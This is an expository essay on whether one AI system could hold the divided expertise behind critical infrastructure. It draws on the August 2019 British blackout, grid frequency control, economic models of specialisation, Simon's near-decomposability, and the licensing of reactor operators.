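# Whether a single AI system can match the cross-domain expertise needed to run critical infrastructure

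## What running critical infrastructure involves and what "a single AI system" could mean

Critical infrastructure is the group of systems, such as electricity, water, gas, transport and communications, whose failure would seriously harm public safety or the economy. Thousands of engineers, operators and technicians keep these systems running, and few of them could do one another's jobs. For example, someone who sets the protective relays on a high-voltage line is not expected to know how to run a sewage works.

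AI companies now sell systems that answer questions and carry out tasks in many fields, and infrastructure operators have started to use them. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research from Australia's national science agency, describes growing use in energy, water, communications, transport, health care and finance. Could one such system hold the expertise now spread across many people, and use it well enough to run the infrastructure? People who argue about this often mean different things by "run", "single" and "match", so these terms need to be defined first.

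### Infrastructure, sectors and operational technology

Since 2001, US law has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Officials had some trouble applying this definition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the federal database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. Federal agencies have since focused more on functions than on lists of assets, and one agency identified 55 "national critical functions". The 2022 European directive, which Springlex (2022) reproduces, starts from services and treats an asset or network as critical if an essential service cannot be provided without it.

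A sector is one branch of critical infrastructure with its own operators, rules and regulator. The American government recognises 16 sectors and gives each a lead agency, such as the Department of Energy for energy and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. In *Sector-Specific Agencies*, the Department of Homeland Security attributes this arrangement to the "unique characteristics, operating models, and risk profiles" of each sector. Ownership adds further divisions. Private companies own more than 80 percent of American energy infrastructure, according to a federal cybersecurity agency figure in the National Security Archive's *Critical Infrastructure*.

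The sectors all rely on operational technology, the sensors, controllers and software that monitor and move physical equipment. The glossary entry *operational technology* (2016) from NIST, the American standards institute, includes industrial control systems, transport systems and building automation. An error in operational technology can open a valve or trip a turbine rather than just corrupt a record, as an error in an office computer might.

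### One electricity network, from milliseconds to decades

Great Britain's electricity grid on the evening of Friday 9 August 2019 is a good example because a single lightning strike involved nearly every layer of its operation, and the companies had to explain their actions afterwards. The main account is National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019). Several companies ran the grid, all within one sector. National Grid ESO, then the system operator, balanced supply and demand across the country. A sister company owned the high-voltage lines in England and Wales. Generating companies ran the power stations, and six distribution companies carried electricity through their own regions to most customers.

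The large generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, which in Britain should be 50 cycles per second (50 Hz). When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Operators therefore watch the frequency to see whether supply is keeping up with demand.

The fastest layer is automatic protection. Lightning struck a line north of London at 4:52pm. Relays, the devices that detect a fault and open circuit breakers, cleared the fault in under a tenth of a second, too fast for any person to take part, and the line returned to service about 20 seconds later. Protection engineers decide beforehand what a relay should treat as a fault, so they must know what faults look like electrically and how neighbouring relays will react to the same disturbance. About 150 MW of small generators disconnected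 at the moment of the strike because of their protection settings, which National Grid ESO regarded as normal. The losses that followed were not normal. According to a timeline in the trade magazine PV Tech, the Hornsea offshore wind farm began shedding output about a quarter of a second after the fault. It lost 737 MW. A steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant also tripped, removing another 244 MW. The frequency then fell so quickly that relays disconnected a further 350 MW of small generators, which added to the shortfall.

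Over the following seconds, the grid has to stop the fall in frequency. NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, sets out the sequence in its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021). For roughly the first 12 seconds, the spinning mass of the generators gives up stored energy and slows the fall. Governors, which work like cruise control in a car, then raise each generator's output. Under a typical governor setting, called 5 percent droop, a frequency error of 5 percent, or 3 Hz on America's 60 Hz system, calls up a generator's full capacity. A dip of 0.1 Hz therefore calls up one thirtieth of capacity, about 20 MW from a 600 MW unit, ignoring the narrow band in which the governor does not respond. Governors stop the fall but do not restore the frequency to its normal level. The engineers who tune them need to understand control theory and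 know the particular machine well.

In Britain that evening, the automatic reserves covered a loss of 1,000 MW, the largest single loss the operator then had to plan for, but the grid had lost 1,481 MW. The reserves still held the frequency at 49.1 Hz, and it had begun to recover when a gas turbine at Little Barford tripped because a valve malfunctioned. At 48.8 Hz, relays cut off about 5 percent of the country's demand as the last automatic defence, using settings the distribution companies had chosen in advance. *What happened on August 9th*, from UKERC, Britain's academic energy research centre, puts the sequence from lightning to the disconnection of 1.1 million customers at less than 80 seconds.

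Dispatch, the work of telling power stations how much to generate, takes minutes. National Grid ESO's control room called up more generation and had the frequency back at 50 Hz by 4:57pm. The distribution companies then reconnected their customers, which they may not do without the system operator's instruction, and finished at 5:37pm. In North America, software does much of the minute-to-minute balancing. Each balancing area computes its "area control error", which, leaving out a small correction for faulty meters, is

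ACE = (actual net flow − scheduled net flow) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

where flows into the area count as negative and B is a negative number, in megawatts per 0.1 Hz, that fixes the area's share of the duty to support frequency. NERC works an example. An area with B = −50 has bought 300 MW, but 310 MW is flowing in, and the frequency is 60.01 Hz. The first term is −10 MW, the second contributes +5 MW, and the error is −5 MW. The area should generate 5 MW more, even though the frequency is already high and a newcomer would probably have turned something down. Dispatchers must understand this, and they must also know what each plant can deliver, which lines are near their limits and what the next failure would do.

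Maintenance runs over weeks and months, and the people who do it know machines better than systems. The failed valve at Little Barford was a problem for a maintenance engineer, and a frequency trace in a national control room would not have revealed it beforehand. About 60 trains in south-east England also shut down when the frequency dropped below 49 Hz, and half of them needed a technician to come and restart them. Crews often can't work on equipment until it is out of service, so the system operator's planners have to schedule these outages around forecast demand.

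Planning and design take years or decades. Engineers at the University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA) include new transmission lines, new generators and power station approvals in this group. These problems are mathematically awkward because a company cannot build part of a line. Planners need long-range forecasts, cost estimates, knowledge of the law and a view about how much risk the public should bear. Britain's rule on how large a loss the reserves must cover was a planning decision. After the blackout, National Grid ESO recommended reviewing whether the country should pay for more reserves, and separately reviewing the protection settings inside the trains.

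Teachers of power engineering describe this arrangement as a hierarchy of timescales. In lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, each layer optimises its own decisions within limits already set by the slower layers. Each also has its own types of analysis, from electromagnetic transients at the fast end to reliability studies at the slow end, and a person can spend a career in one layer. These layers all belong to the power sector, while the stranded trains belonged to another, whose own regulator published a separate report.

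### Four meanings of "a single AI system"

A general AI system is built to perform tasks in many fields rather than a single task. Tasks are hard to count because one use can be described in several ways. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) gives the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media site, whose use could be called "social media", "translation" or merely predicting the next piece of text. The paper counts the tasks that outside users can ask the system to perform, regardless of how the system works inside. A recommendation engine with trillions of parameters is therefore specialised if it offers only recommendations.

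"General" does not settle what "single" means. There are at least four candidates, and the differences between them will matter a good deal.

1. One running agent. A single program, in continuous operation with one memory, watches every network and acts on all of them.
2. Many copies of one model. A model is the product of training, a large file of numbers that a computer runs to generate answers. Each operator runs its own copy. The copies share their training and nothing that has happened since.
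3. One coordinating model with specialist tools. A general model receives the request, sends parts of it to specialist models and engineering simulators, and assembles the results.
4. One vendor's model, adapted separately. Every operator starts from the same product, then trains it further or connects it to its own manuals and records, so that the versions drift apart.

In *The gathering swarm*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Gharbawi suggests that general intelligence might emerge from many narrow agents with nobody in charge, rather than from the one running agent that popular discussion tends to assume. He expects such a swarm to be more robust, because it has no single point of failure, and harder to supervise, because no one component is responsible for what happens. The swarm has neither a coordinator nor a common model, so it falls outside all four candidates and is an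 alternative to a single system.

A hypothetical case shows why the choice matters. An electricity company and a water company both rely on AI advice, and the underlying model has one error: its answers describe a certain kind of pump as restarting by itself after a dip in frequency, when someone has to go and restart it.

If each company runs its own copy of the model, each copy will do as well on an engineering exam as one running agent built on the same model, so the two arrangements differ in risk but not in expertise. With separate copies, the electricity company plans its reconnections and the water company plans its staffing on the same mistake, and neither has any reason to suspect the other's plan. Suppose the model is wrong on one question in a hundred. Two independent advisers with that error rate would both be wrong on the same question about once in ten thousand, while two identical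 copies would both be wrong once in a hundred. One running agent would make the same error, but it can see both plans when the first pump fails to start, and a single correction fixes both. It may also control both companies' equipment, so a different mistake could do more damage before anyone stepped in.

Using a coordinating model also changes the answer about expertise. The model gets the pump question wrong on its own, but the whole arrangement gets it right if the model uses a simulator in which the pump behaves as real pumps do. With separately adapted versions, the water company's maintenance records may have corrected the error in its version while the electricity company's version still contains it, so "the system" has no single level of expertise. Both companies still depend on the vendor, and Thapa and colleagues warn that a compromise anywhere in the chain of data, software and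 updates behind an AI product can expose otherwise unconnected organisations.

The stranded trains are a mechanical example of the same thing. They were all of one class, and each could have passed its inspection that morning. They stopped together, in what engineers call a common-cause failure, because they all responded the same way to the same dip.

### Three meanings of "match"

The least demanding standard for matching human experts is passing their exams. An exam covers knowledge that someone has written down, and it usually supplies all the facts needed for the answer. Still, an AI system that passed the qualifying exams for protection engineers, dispatchers and water engineers would have done something that hardly any human has.

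Doing the experts' daily work requires more. El-Mhamdi and colleagues draw on a long tradition in the sociology of work that distinguishes the task (what the rules prescribe) from the action (what the worker does). Research in this tradition has repeatedly found that workers do more than the rules prescribe. A dispatcher's day includes conflicting forecasts, a meter that has given odd readings for days, and a phone call from a power station about a repair that will overrun. To match a dispatcher in this sense, a system would have to make acceptable decisions day after day from information like this.

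Rare emergencies pose a different problem because there may be little or no past experience to learn from. Before the automatic disconnection of August 2019, Britain had gone more than a decade without one on that scale. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply in a cascade that lasted about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) records that nearly 60 million people were without power and that the last supplies returned after around 17 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened 49 experts to find out why the blackout happened. Its *28 April 2025 Blackout* summarises their conclusion that many factors had combined, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and differences in how voltage was regulated.

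An emergency that unfolds in 90 seconds leaves operators very little time to think. People apply their expertise mostly beforehand, when they choose settings and reserves, and in the hours afterwards, when they must rebuild a dead network piece by piece without causing another collapse. To match the experts in an emergency, an AI system would need more than speed, because it would have to match them at both preparation and restoration.

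### The sceptic's argument and the optimist's

Sceptics and optimists both begin from the fact that engineers have divided this work among themselves. The sceptic argues as follows.

1. Engineers, companies and governments divide infrastructure expertise by sector, by component and often by site, and they have good reasons for doing so.
2. Those reasons hold for whoever or whatever does the work, including an AI system.
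3. If the reasons hold for an AI system, then no single AI system can have and use all the expertise needed to run the infrastructure.
4. So no single AI system can run it all.

The sceptic can support the first premise with the layers of the British grid, where the dispatcher's problem and the protection engineer's problem differ in speed, in mathematics and in what counts as a good answer. For the second premise, El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that a learner that takes in everything may need far more computing resources than several specialists would. They think this applies to both algorithms and human organisations. Scientists, for example, have formed specialised communities without anyone ordering them to.

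The optimist's argument runs the other way.

1. Engineers divide infrastructure expertise because one human being can learn, remember and attend to only so much.
2. AI systems do not have those limits, or have them so much more loosely that they no longer force a division.
3. If nothing but those limits keeps the knowledge apart, a system without them can bring it together.
4. So a single AI system can integrate the knowledge of all the sectors.

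Some evidence also supports the optimistic view. The UTSA engineers observe that their profession has long treated fast and slow grid problems separately "for simplicity and ease of analysis", which seems to reflect a human limit. They then solved together the problems of setting generator outputs every few minutes and keeping the grid stable over the following seconds. On a simulated network with ten generators, the joint solution greatly reduced frequency swings after a disturbance at no extra operating cost.

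Stein's paradox also supports the optimist's side, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues present it fairly even though they favour specialised systems. Stein showed that when three or more quantities are estimated at once, even unrelated ones, some method of pooling the data does at least as well as estimating each quantity from its own data. Its total expected squared error is never larger, whatever the true values are, and is sometimes smaller. The estimate of any one quantity may still get worse, because the improvement is only in the total.

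Someone could accept both the sceptic's conclusion about running the infrastructure and the optimist's conclusion about integrating knowledge, by holding that one system might know everything relevant and still be the wrong thing to put in charge. The sceptic and the optimist disagree directly in their first premises, about why engineers divided the work.

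## Why human engineering expertise is divided by domain and component

Engineers in early nineteenth-century Britain did not specialise much. Civil engineers founded a society in 1818, mechanical engineers in 1847, electrical engineers in 1871 and automobile engineers in 1906, followed by chemical engineers and others. The economics article *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994) attributes much of this specialisation to the growth of knowledge.

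The growth of knowledge only partly explains why engineering expertise is divided. The other causes matter to both sceptics and optimists about AI, because those specific to humans, such as slow learning or a forty-year career, might not apply to an AI system, while those that come from the machinery or the law would.

### Learning takes years, and there is more to learn

A company can buy a turbine in an afternoon, but it can't acquire an engineer's knowledge of the turbine that way, because each new engineer has to learn it at human speed. Jones (2008) builds an economic theory on this difference in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*. If each generation of inventors adds to the stock of knowledge, the next has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for work, or study a narrower field, which makes them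 depend on colleagues. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor, which Ted Hoff conceived and developed with Stan Mazor. Neither of them really knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin, who did.

Jones pictures the knowledge behind a product, such as an aeroplane, as a circle with depth D. An engineer who covers a fraction b of the circle has to learn b × D, and her education costs (b × D)^ε, where ε is positive. Designing the product requires the whole circle, so the smallest possible team has 1/b members, rounded up. An engineer who covers half the circle needs one colleague. If the depth doubles and she spends no more on her education, she covers a quarter of the circle and needs three.

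To see whether real inventors behave like this, Jones studied 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999 and found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors on a public-records website. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technological fields. Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone became about 6 percent less likely per decade to change fields from one patent to the next.

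Jones also compared fields, measuring the depth of each by counting the earlier patents that each new patent cited, directly or through other patents. Deeper fields had larger teams, and their inventors switched fields less often but did not start noticeably later. The average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of the 36 fields. Jones explains this by how people choose careers. If drug research took many more years of study than furniture design and paid no better over a lifetime, people would choose furniture design until the incomes evened out. In equilibrium, people of the same generation invest about the same amount in education whichever field they choose, so those who enter a deeper field learn a smaller share of it.

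Jones's study of inventors is good evidence that people respond to a growing body of knowledge by specializing more narrowly. It is weaker evidence about control rooms, because it did not cover operators, and Jones warns that the inventors with known ages were not a random sample. Power systems were also not an extreme case, averaging 1.94 inventors per patent, compared with 2.91 for drugs and 1.41 for amusement devices.

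Almost every step of Jones's explanation depends on human biology. He mentions passing knowledge between generations faster as one way to escape the burden of knowledge, though he expects physiology to limit this. That limit does not apply to a trained AI model, which its owner can copy onto as many computers as are available to run it. But each copy contains only what the original learned, and some engineering knowledge is unwritten or specific to one site.

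### Specialists are worth having until they cost too much to coordinate

Long training explains why nobody knows everything, but not why specialities stop narrowing where they do. The economists Becker and Murphy remark that labour economists could divide into ever smaller specialities. Protection engineers could do the same.

Specialising is worthwhile because people benefit more from study and practice when they use the skill more often. A surgeon who operates every day has more reason to study surgery than a doctor who operates occasionally. Adam Smith thought the size of the market was the main limit on specialisation, since a narrow specialist needs enough customers. Becker and Murphy disagree, pointing out that several pin factories operated in Smith's England and could have merged to specialise further, yet stayed separate.

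The more common limit on specialisation, in their view, is the difficulty of getting specialists to work together. Members of a large team may shirk because each receives only a small share of what the team earns. Someone whose contribution is essential can hold out for better terms. People also pass on misleading information or fail to coordinate their work with others. This difficulty is why most children's doctors treat all the common illnesses. Parents often don't know what is wrong, and would otherwise have to take a sick child from one specialist to the next. Childhood cancer demands so much extra knowledge that doctors specialise in it anyway.

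Becker and Murphy put the gain and the cost into one equation:

y = A × n^θ − λ × n^β

Here y is net output per worker, and n is the number of specialists in a team, each of whom does 1/n of the tasks. A is the general level of productivity, and θ measures how strongly narrower work raises output. λ is the level of coordination costs, and β measures how fast they grow with team size. The original equation also multiplies the first term by a factor for workers' general knowledge, which can stay at 1 for now.

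Enlarging the team is worthwhile as long as the extra output exceeds the extra cost. A slightly larger team adds θ × A × n^(θ−1) to each worker's output and β × λ × n^(β−1) to each worker's coordination cost. Setting these equal gives the best team size:

n* = (θA / λβ)^(1/(β − θ))

In the formula, β must be larger than θ so that costs eventually exceed gains. If A = 10, θ = 0.5, β = 1 and λ = 0.5, output before costs is 10 times the square root of n, the coordination cost is half of n, and the best team size is (5/0.5)² = 100 members.

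| Specialists in the team | Output per worker before costs | Coordination cost per worker | Net output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 25 | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 225 | 150 | 112.5 | 37.5 |
| 400 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

With these numbers, 400 specialists spend everything they produce on coordinating with one another. If the coordination cost λ falls by half, to 0.25, the best team grows from 100 to 400 and net output per worker doubles to 100. If λ stays at 0.5 and the gain from specialising drops to θ = 0.25, the best team shrinks to about 9. (In the article A itself depends on θ, because θ affects how workers divide their time between learning and working. Allowing for that gives about 13 instead of 9.)

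In the model, specialising helps because learning uses up working time. Someone who does ten jobs has to learn ten skills and then uses each of them a tenth as much. If skill did not depend on the worker's own hours of study, θ would be zero, dividing the work would bring no gain, and the best team would have one member. Copies of a trained AI system come close to this case, which favours a generalist. The developer pays for the training once, and a copy that answers questions about relays all day loses nothing by also knowing about pumps.

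AI systems may also coordinate more easily than people, which would favour more specialists rather than fewer, and those specialists could themselves be AI systems. Programs can exchange long messages in seconds, whereas people, as the social scientist Herbert Simon observed, can carry on only one conversation at a time. The two effects can cancel out. With θ at 0.25, λ would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.08 to bring the best team size back up to 100. The equation alone doesn't show whether one general system or a hundred narrow ones would do better.

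The factor for general knowledge complicates the optimist's case further. Doubling it, like halving the coordination cost, raises the best team size from 100 to 400. Becker and Murphy assume that general knowledge makes each hour of specialised study more productive, and they use this to explain why workers became more specialised as economies advanced. The same could happen with AI. If broad training makes a model easier to train further on turbines, its developer has a reason to turn it into a turbine specialist. A generalist model is the better choice only if this further training adds little.

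El-Mhamdi and colleagues make a related point with David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. An agent that is better at everything can still gain by leaving some tasks to a weaker agent, because it can then spend its time on the tasks where its advantage is greatest. The argument depends on capacity being scarce, as it is for a country's workforce, and is much weaker if an operator can start another copy of the better system.

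Some coordination problems would also remain even if the same AI model replaced all the staff at an electricity company and a water company. The companies would still have different owners and sometimes conflicting interests, and either could withhold information that the other needs.

### Systems come in parts that interact weakly

Engineers could hardly have divided the work of running a power station if every part affected every other part equally. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) uses a story about two watchmakers to introduce a reason why complex systems so often have more or less separate parts.

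In Simon's parable, Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers often interrupt them by telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes the watch from ten larger units, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. If the chance of an interruption while adding a part is one in a hundred, Tempus completes a watch in only about 44 of every million attempts, whereas Hora completes nine out of ten of the units he starts. Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch, but this undercounts the time Hora spends on the units he finishes. Correcting for that roughly halves the figure.

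Systems built from stable parts are much quicker to assemble. Simon was mainly interested in biological evolution, but his reasoning also applies to anything that people build in stages or repair after a collapse, such as an electricity grid that crews restore section by section.

The parts of such a system still affect one another. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. He describes the building with a table giving, for each pair of cubicles, the rate at which heat flows between them per degree of temperature difference. The rate is high for neighbours in the same room, low for neighbours on either side of a wall, and zero for cubicles that don't touch.

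Suppose a wall separates two rooms, a partition divides each room into two cubicles, and the partitions pass heat a hundred times as readily as the wall. If a temperature difference between cubicles in the same room halves in 20 minutes, a difference between the rooms takes about 33 hours to halve. Over a few hours, each room settles to its own temperature almost independently of the other. Over several days, the rooms influence each other, but only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough. Simon's general result is that the parts of a nearly decomposable system behave almost independently in the short run, while in the long run each part depends only on the aggregate behavior of the others.

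The British grid has something of this structure. An engineer who tunes a governor in Wales does not need to know who is using electricity in Glasgow, because the combined effect of that use is reflected in a single measurement, the grid's frequency. People who work on different machines can therefore do their jobs without consulting one another. But in the August 2019 blackout, disruption also spread through the frequency to trains whose designers had probably given little thought to offshore wind farms.

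In his introduction to a reprint of Simon's article, the philosopher Paul Cilliers calls the assumption of near-decomposability "a little optimistic". Some connections cut across the hierarchy, and because they are nonlinear, their effects are hard to predict in any general way. He would rather describe complex systems as both decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time. The blackout supports his view to some extent, because the grid behaved like a set of separate parts on most days but stopped doing so within seconds.

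Simon was unsure whether people can understand the world because it is made of parts, or whether it only seems that way because they fail to notice whatever doesn't fit that pattern. They might miss it because analysing it would take more memory and computation than they have. He thought the first explanation was at least half of the truth, but did not settle the question.

To the extent that infrastructure really does divide into weakly interacting parts, it does so for an AI system as well. This gives sceptics only limited support, because weak interaction makes the work easier to divide but doesn't make it harder for one person or machine to know about both relays and pumps. It also limits the benefit of combining expertise, since there is little to gain from combining knowledge of two things that hardly affect each other. Most of the benefit would come from the links between parts, especially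 those that human analysts have missed or left out for convenience. The Texas engineers who solved fast and slow grid problems together seem to have found one such link.

### Firms know their components better than the links between them

Someone has to understand the links between components, and firms are often bad at keeping track of them. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) distinguishes component knowledge, which concerns how one part works and fails, from architectural knowledge, which concerns how the parts fit together and affect one another. The paper's example is an electric fan. A company that makes large ceiling fans, with the motor hidden and insulated against noise, understands motors and blades. A portable fan has much the same parts, but its motor sits in the room beside the blade, and the weight of the housing affects how well the blade performs. The company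 therefore has to learn about relationships it could previously ignore.

When a technology is new, engineers experiment with many arrangements of the parts. Once the industry settles on a standard design, companies compete by improving the components and organise their engineers by component, with a motor group and a blade group, for example. Their architectural knowledge, or knowledge of how the parts fit together, becomes habit, reflected in who talks to whom, what information people feel safe to ignore, and which solution they try first. These habits save a great deal of effort, and nobody examines them as long as they work.

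Kasper Instruments shows what can go wrong. The company made aligners, machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers by shining light through a patterned mask. In 1973 it supplied about half the market for contact aligners, which press the mask against the wafer. Contact can damage the mask, so the industry began moving to proximity aligners, which hold the mask a small distance away. Kasper was also early to proximity alignment, adding a proximity setting to its contact machine that same year.

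The setting didn't work well, and customers rarely used it. In a contact aligner, the mechanism that sets the gap only has to separate the mask from the wafer while the operator lines them up, so its precision hardly matters. In a proximity aligner, image quality depends on that gap, and the precision of the gap depends on how the mechanism fits with the rest of the machine. Kasper's engineers made slight changes to the old mechanism and treated the job as a routine extension of the product line. When customers complained, Kasper blamed processing errors, which it believed had caused most of the trouble with its contact machines. When Canon brought out a proximity aligner with a redesigned gap mechanism, a team at Kasper examined the machine and concluded that it was a copy of their own. Canon took 67 percent of all proximity aligner sales up to 1986, while Kasper, which left the industry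 in 1981, took 8 percent.

Henderson and Clark interviewed more than a hundred people and checked their histories of the firms with them. They found the same pattern in four successive generations of aligner, and each time the leading company lost its position. One of these companies, GCA, had organised its engineers by component, so few were responsible for understanding how the components interacted. Another, Kasper, also struggled with automatic alignment and high-volume manufacturing and changed its top management several times, so it is hard to tell how much of its decline came from outdated architectural knowledge. *Architectural knowledge generation* (2019), a later study of complex products, found that firms could not perfectly separate component knowledge from architectural knowledge, so the distinction is one of degree.

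Infrastructure operators can face a similar problem even with familiar equipment. Small generators and the relays that disconnect them are ordinary machines, but thousands of them on a grid designed around large power stations change how the whole grid responds to a disturbance. A specialist in either machine could easily overlook this.

An AI system could have made Kasper's mistake too. A single system has no separate departments that might fail to talk to each other, but Kasper's engineers misread the complaints because of what they had learned from experience, and a model trained on the company's service records could have learned the same lesson. There may also be little material from which to learn a better one. In *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio*, a position paper that recommends training AI on a factory-building game, Kant (2025) observes that expertise about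 whole systems is scarcer than expertise about components, and so is the training data. Kant gives no measurements, but the claim is plausible because an organisation that keeps its architectural knowledge in habits doesn't write much of it down.

A coordinating model with specialist tools would bring back some of the problems of divided expertise. It has to route each question to a tool, and if its developers based the routing on last decade's grid, it could send some questions to the wrong tool for years.

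### People chose some of the divisions on purpose

In the 2019 blackout, the distribution companies had to wait for the system operator's instruction before reconnecting customers, because doing so at the wrong moment could have pulled the frequency down again. This division of labour would exist even if every engineer in every company were an expert on the whole grid.

Licensing reserves certain work for people who have shown they can do it, often within one field, and the licensing body can revoke the licence if they do it badly. People who may be held liable for harm also have a good reason to refuse work they don't understand and to make clear where their responsibility ends. An engineer who approves a dam's concrete, for example, will want it on record that someone else approved the electrical equipment.

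El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare general AI systems with general practitioners, who have less freedom under medical rules to operate on an eye than ophthalmologists do. They think it absurd that the European Union's AI Act places more restrictions on some specialised models than on models with general capabilities. The comparison is partly fair, but general practitioners face those limits because they lack training in eye surgery. Restricting an AI system that demonstrably had the relevant skill would require a different argument.

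Assigning design, operation and inspection to different people helps guard against mistakes and conflicts of interest. A designer who checks her own work is likely to miss the same thing twice, and an operator under pressure to keep a plant running may be tempted to pass a doubtful valve. An independent inspector helps with both problems, even if the inspector knows no more than the designer or the operator.

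Software engineers similarly divide a large program into modules and give each module only the access its task requires, so that a faulty or hacked module can do limited damage. El-Mhamdi and colleagues liken this to the separation of powers in a constitution. They also point to the company towns of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, where the main employer owned most of the shops and housing and often ran the schools. They argue that no organisation can be employer, priest, carer and policeman at once and do all of it well. This is only an analogy as evidence about AI, but it identifies a danger that greater competence would not remove, since a very capable company could have abused its position more effectively.

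These safeguards still matter when AI does the work, even if people invented them to deal with human weaknesses. An inspector on the operator's payroll might overlook a fault to keep a job. A computer program does not have that motive, but its vendor has an interest in keeping its contracts. Copies of one model also share errors, so if they choose the relay settings, apply them and inspect them, the three roles are not independent.

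A court can't punish an AI model, so some person or company has to be liable for what it does. A careful engineer won't sign off on a decision she can't follow. If the law continues to require an engineer's signature, the limits of human learning will still restrict which decisions can be approved, even if the system itself doesn't have those limits.

### Which causes would bind an AI system

The sceptic's second premise, that the reasons for dividing expertise hold for whoever or whatever does the work, is only partly true. It holds for the deliberate safeguards, although these restrict what one system may do rather than what it can know, but not for the burden of knowledge, the reason people usually mention first. The optimist was right that human limits explain much of the division, but wrong that they explain all of it.

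Coordination costs don't fit into one group, because some come from the slowness of human communication and others from conflicts between owners. Unlike the other causes, they limit specialisation and encourage it only when they fall. Architectural knowledge is also hard to classify, because its neglect began as a human habit but has left sparse records that any newcomer has to deal with.

| Cause | Would it bind an AI system? |
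|---|---|
| **Limits of human minds** | |
| Learning takes years, and each person starts from nothing | Hardly. Copies of a model share one course of training. |
| Skill improves when a person concentrates on few tasks | Only if further narrow training still improves a model that already has a broad one. |
| People communicate slowly | Hardly. Faster communication could favour many AI specialists over one generalist. |
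| Firms organise by component and stop noticing the links | Partly. One system has no departments, but it can learn the same blind spots from a firm's records. |
| **Features of the engineered world** | |
| Parts interact weakly most of the time | Yes, but this makes division cheap without making it necessary. |
| Few records describe how whole systems behave | Yes, until someone collects better ones. |
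| Companies have separate owners and conflicting interests | Yes, for as long as the ownership stays divided. |
| **Safeguards chosen on purpose** | |
| Licensing and liability | Yes, unless lawmakers change the rules. They bind the people who answer for the system. |
| Separation of designer, operator and inspector | Yes, and the case for it is stronger if one model could fill all three roles. |

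## Knowledge that is unwritten or belongs to one site

Much of the knowledge that keeps a plant running is missing from the books and manuals that AI developers use to train their models. An operator may know that one pump changes pitch a few days before it fails, or that somebody swapped two labels on a panel years ago. Such knowledge can be missing for at least four reasons. Only one has to do with what people can put into words, though sceptics often call all of it tacit knowledge and conclude that an AI system can't acquire it.

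### Polanyi's argument and three other obstacles

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but they can't explain how in enough detail for a stranger to do the same. Tacit knowledge is this kind of skill, which a person can use but cannot fully put into words.

Tacit knowledge is a serious problem for a programmer who writes rules by hand, because somebody has to state the rules first. It is a smaller problem for machine learning, which can capture procedures that people find hard to describe, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge. Face recognition software, for example, learned from photographs without anyone having to explain what makes a face familiar. Polanyi's argument therefore does not settle whether an AI system can learn a tacit skill from examples. That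 depends on whether anyone has recorded experts using the skill, or can let the system practise it.

Undocumented knowledge is easy to state, but nobody has written it down. A technician who once fitted a bypass around a valve could explain it in a minute, so the remedy is to ask her before she retires. Confidential knowledge is on file, but its owner won't release it. An electricity company, for example, has good reason to keep its relay settings from outsiders, so an AI developer would need its permission or a model that runs inside the company's network. Out-of-date knowledge is on file and available, but wrong, and the only remedy is for someone to inspect the equipment. This may be the most dangerous of the four for an AI system, because the system might notice that a drawing is missing, but an old drawing looks just like a correct one.

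### A licence for one plant

American nuclear regulation treats an expert from another plant as partly a beginner. A reactor operator's licence is valid only at the plant where the operator trained and took the tests, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor Operator Licensing*. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which issues the licences.)

How much practical experience a candidate needs before training starts depends on where they gained it. One route in an NRC eligibility summary is work as an operator who does not yet hold a licence. This route requires six months at the same site, 12 months at another plant with the same broad type of reactor, or 18 months at a plant with a different type. A month elsewhere counts as a half or a third of a month on site. These ratios are conventions rather than measurements, but they suggest that people in the industry expect a good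 deal of an operator's knowledge, though far from all of it, to apply at another plant.

Training at the site then usually takes 18 to 24 months. The federal regulations, reproduced with later amendments in eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* (1987), require each trainee to make at least five significant changes with the reactor's controls, on the plant itself or on a simulator of that plant, but set no number of simulator hours. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* (2025) gives changing the reactor's power by 10 percent as an example. A simulator used for this purpose must reproduce the plant's most recent load of fuel. The exam for reactor operators has 75 site-specific written questions, a walk through the plant and a demonstration on its simulator.

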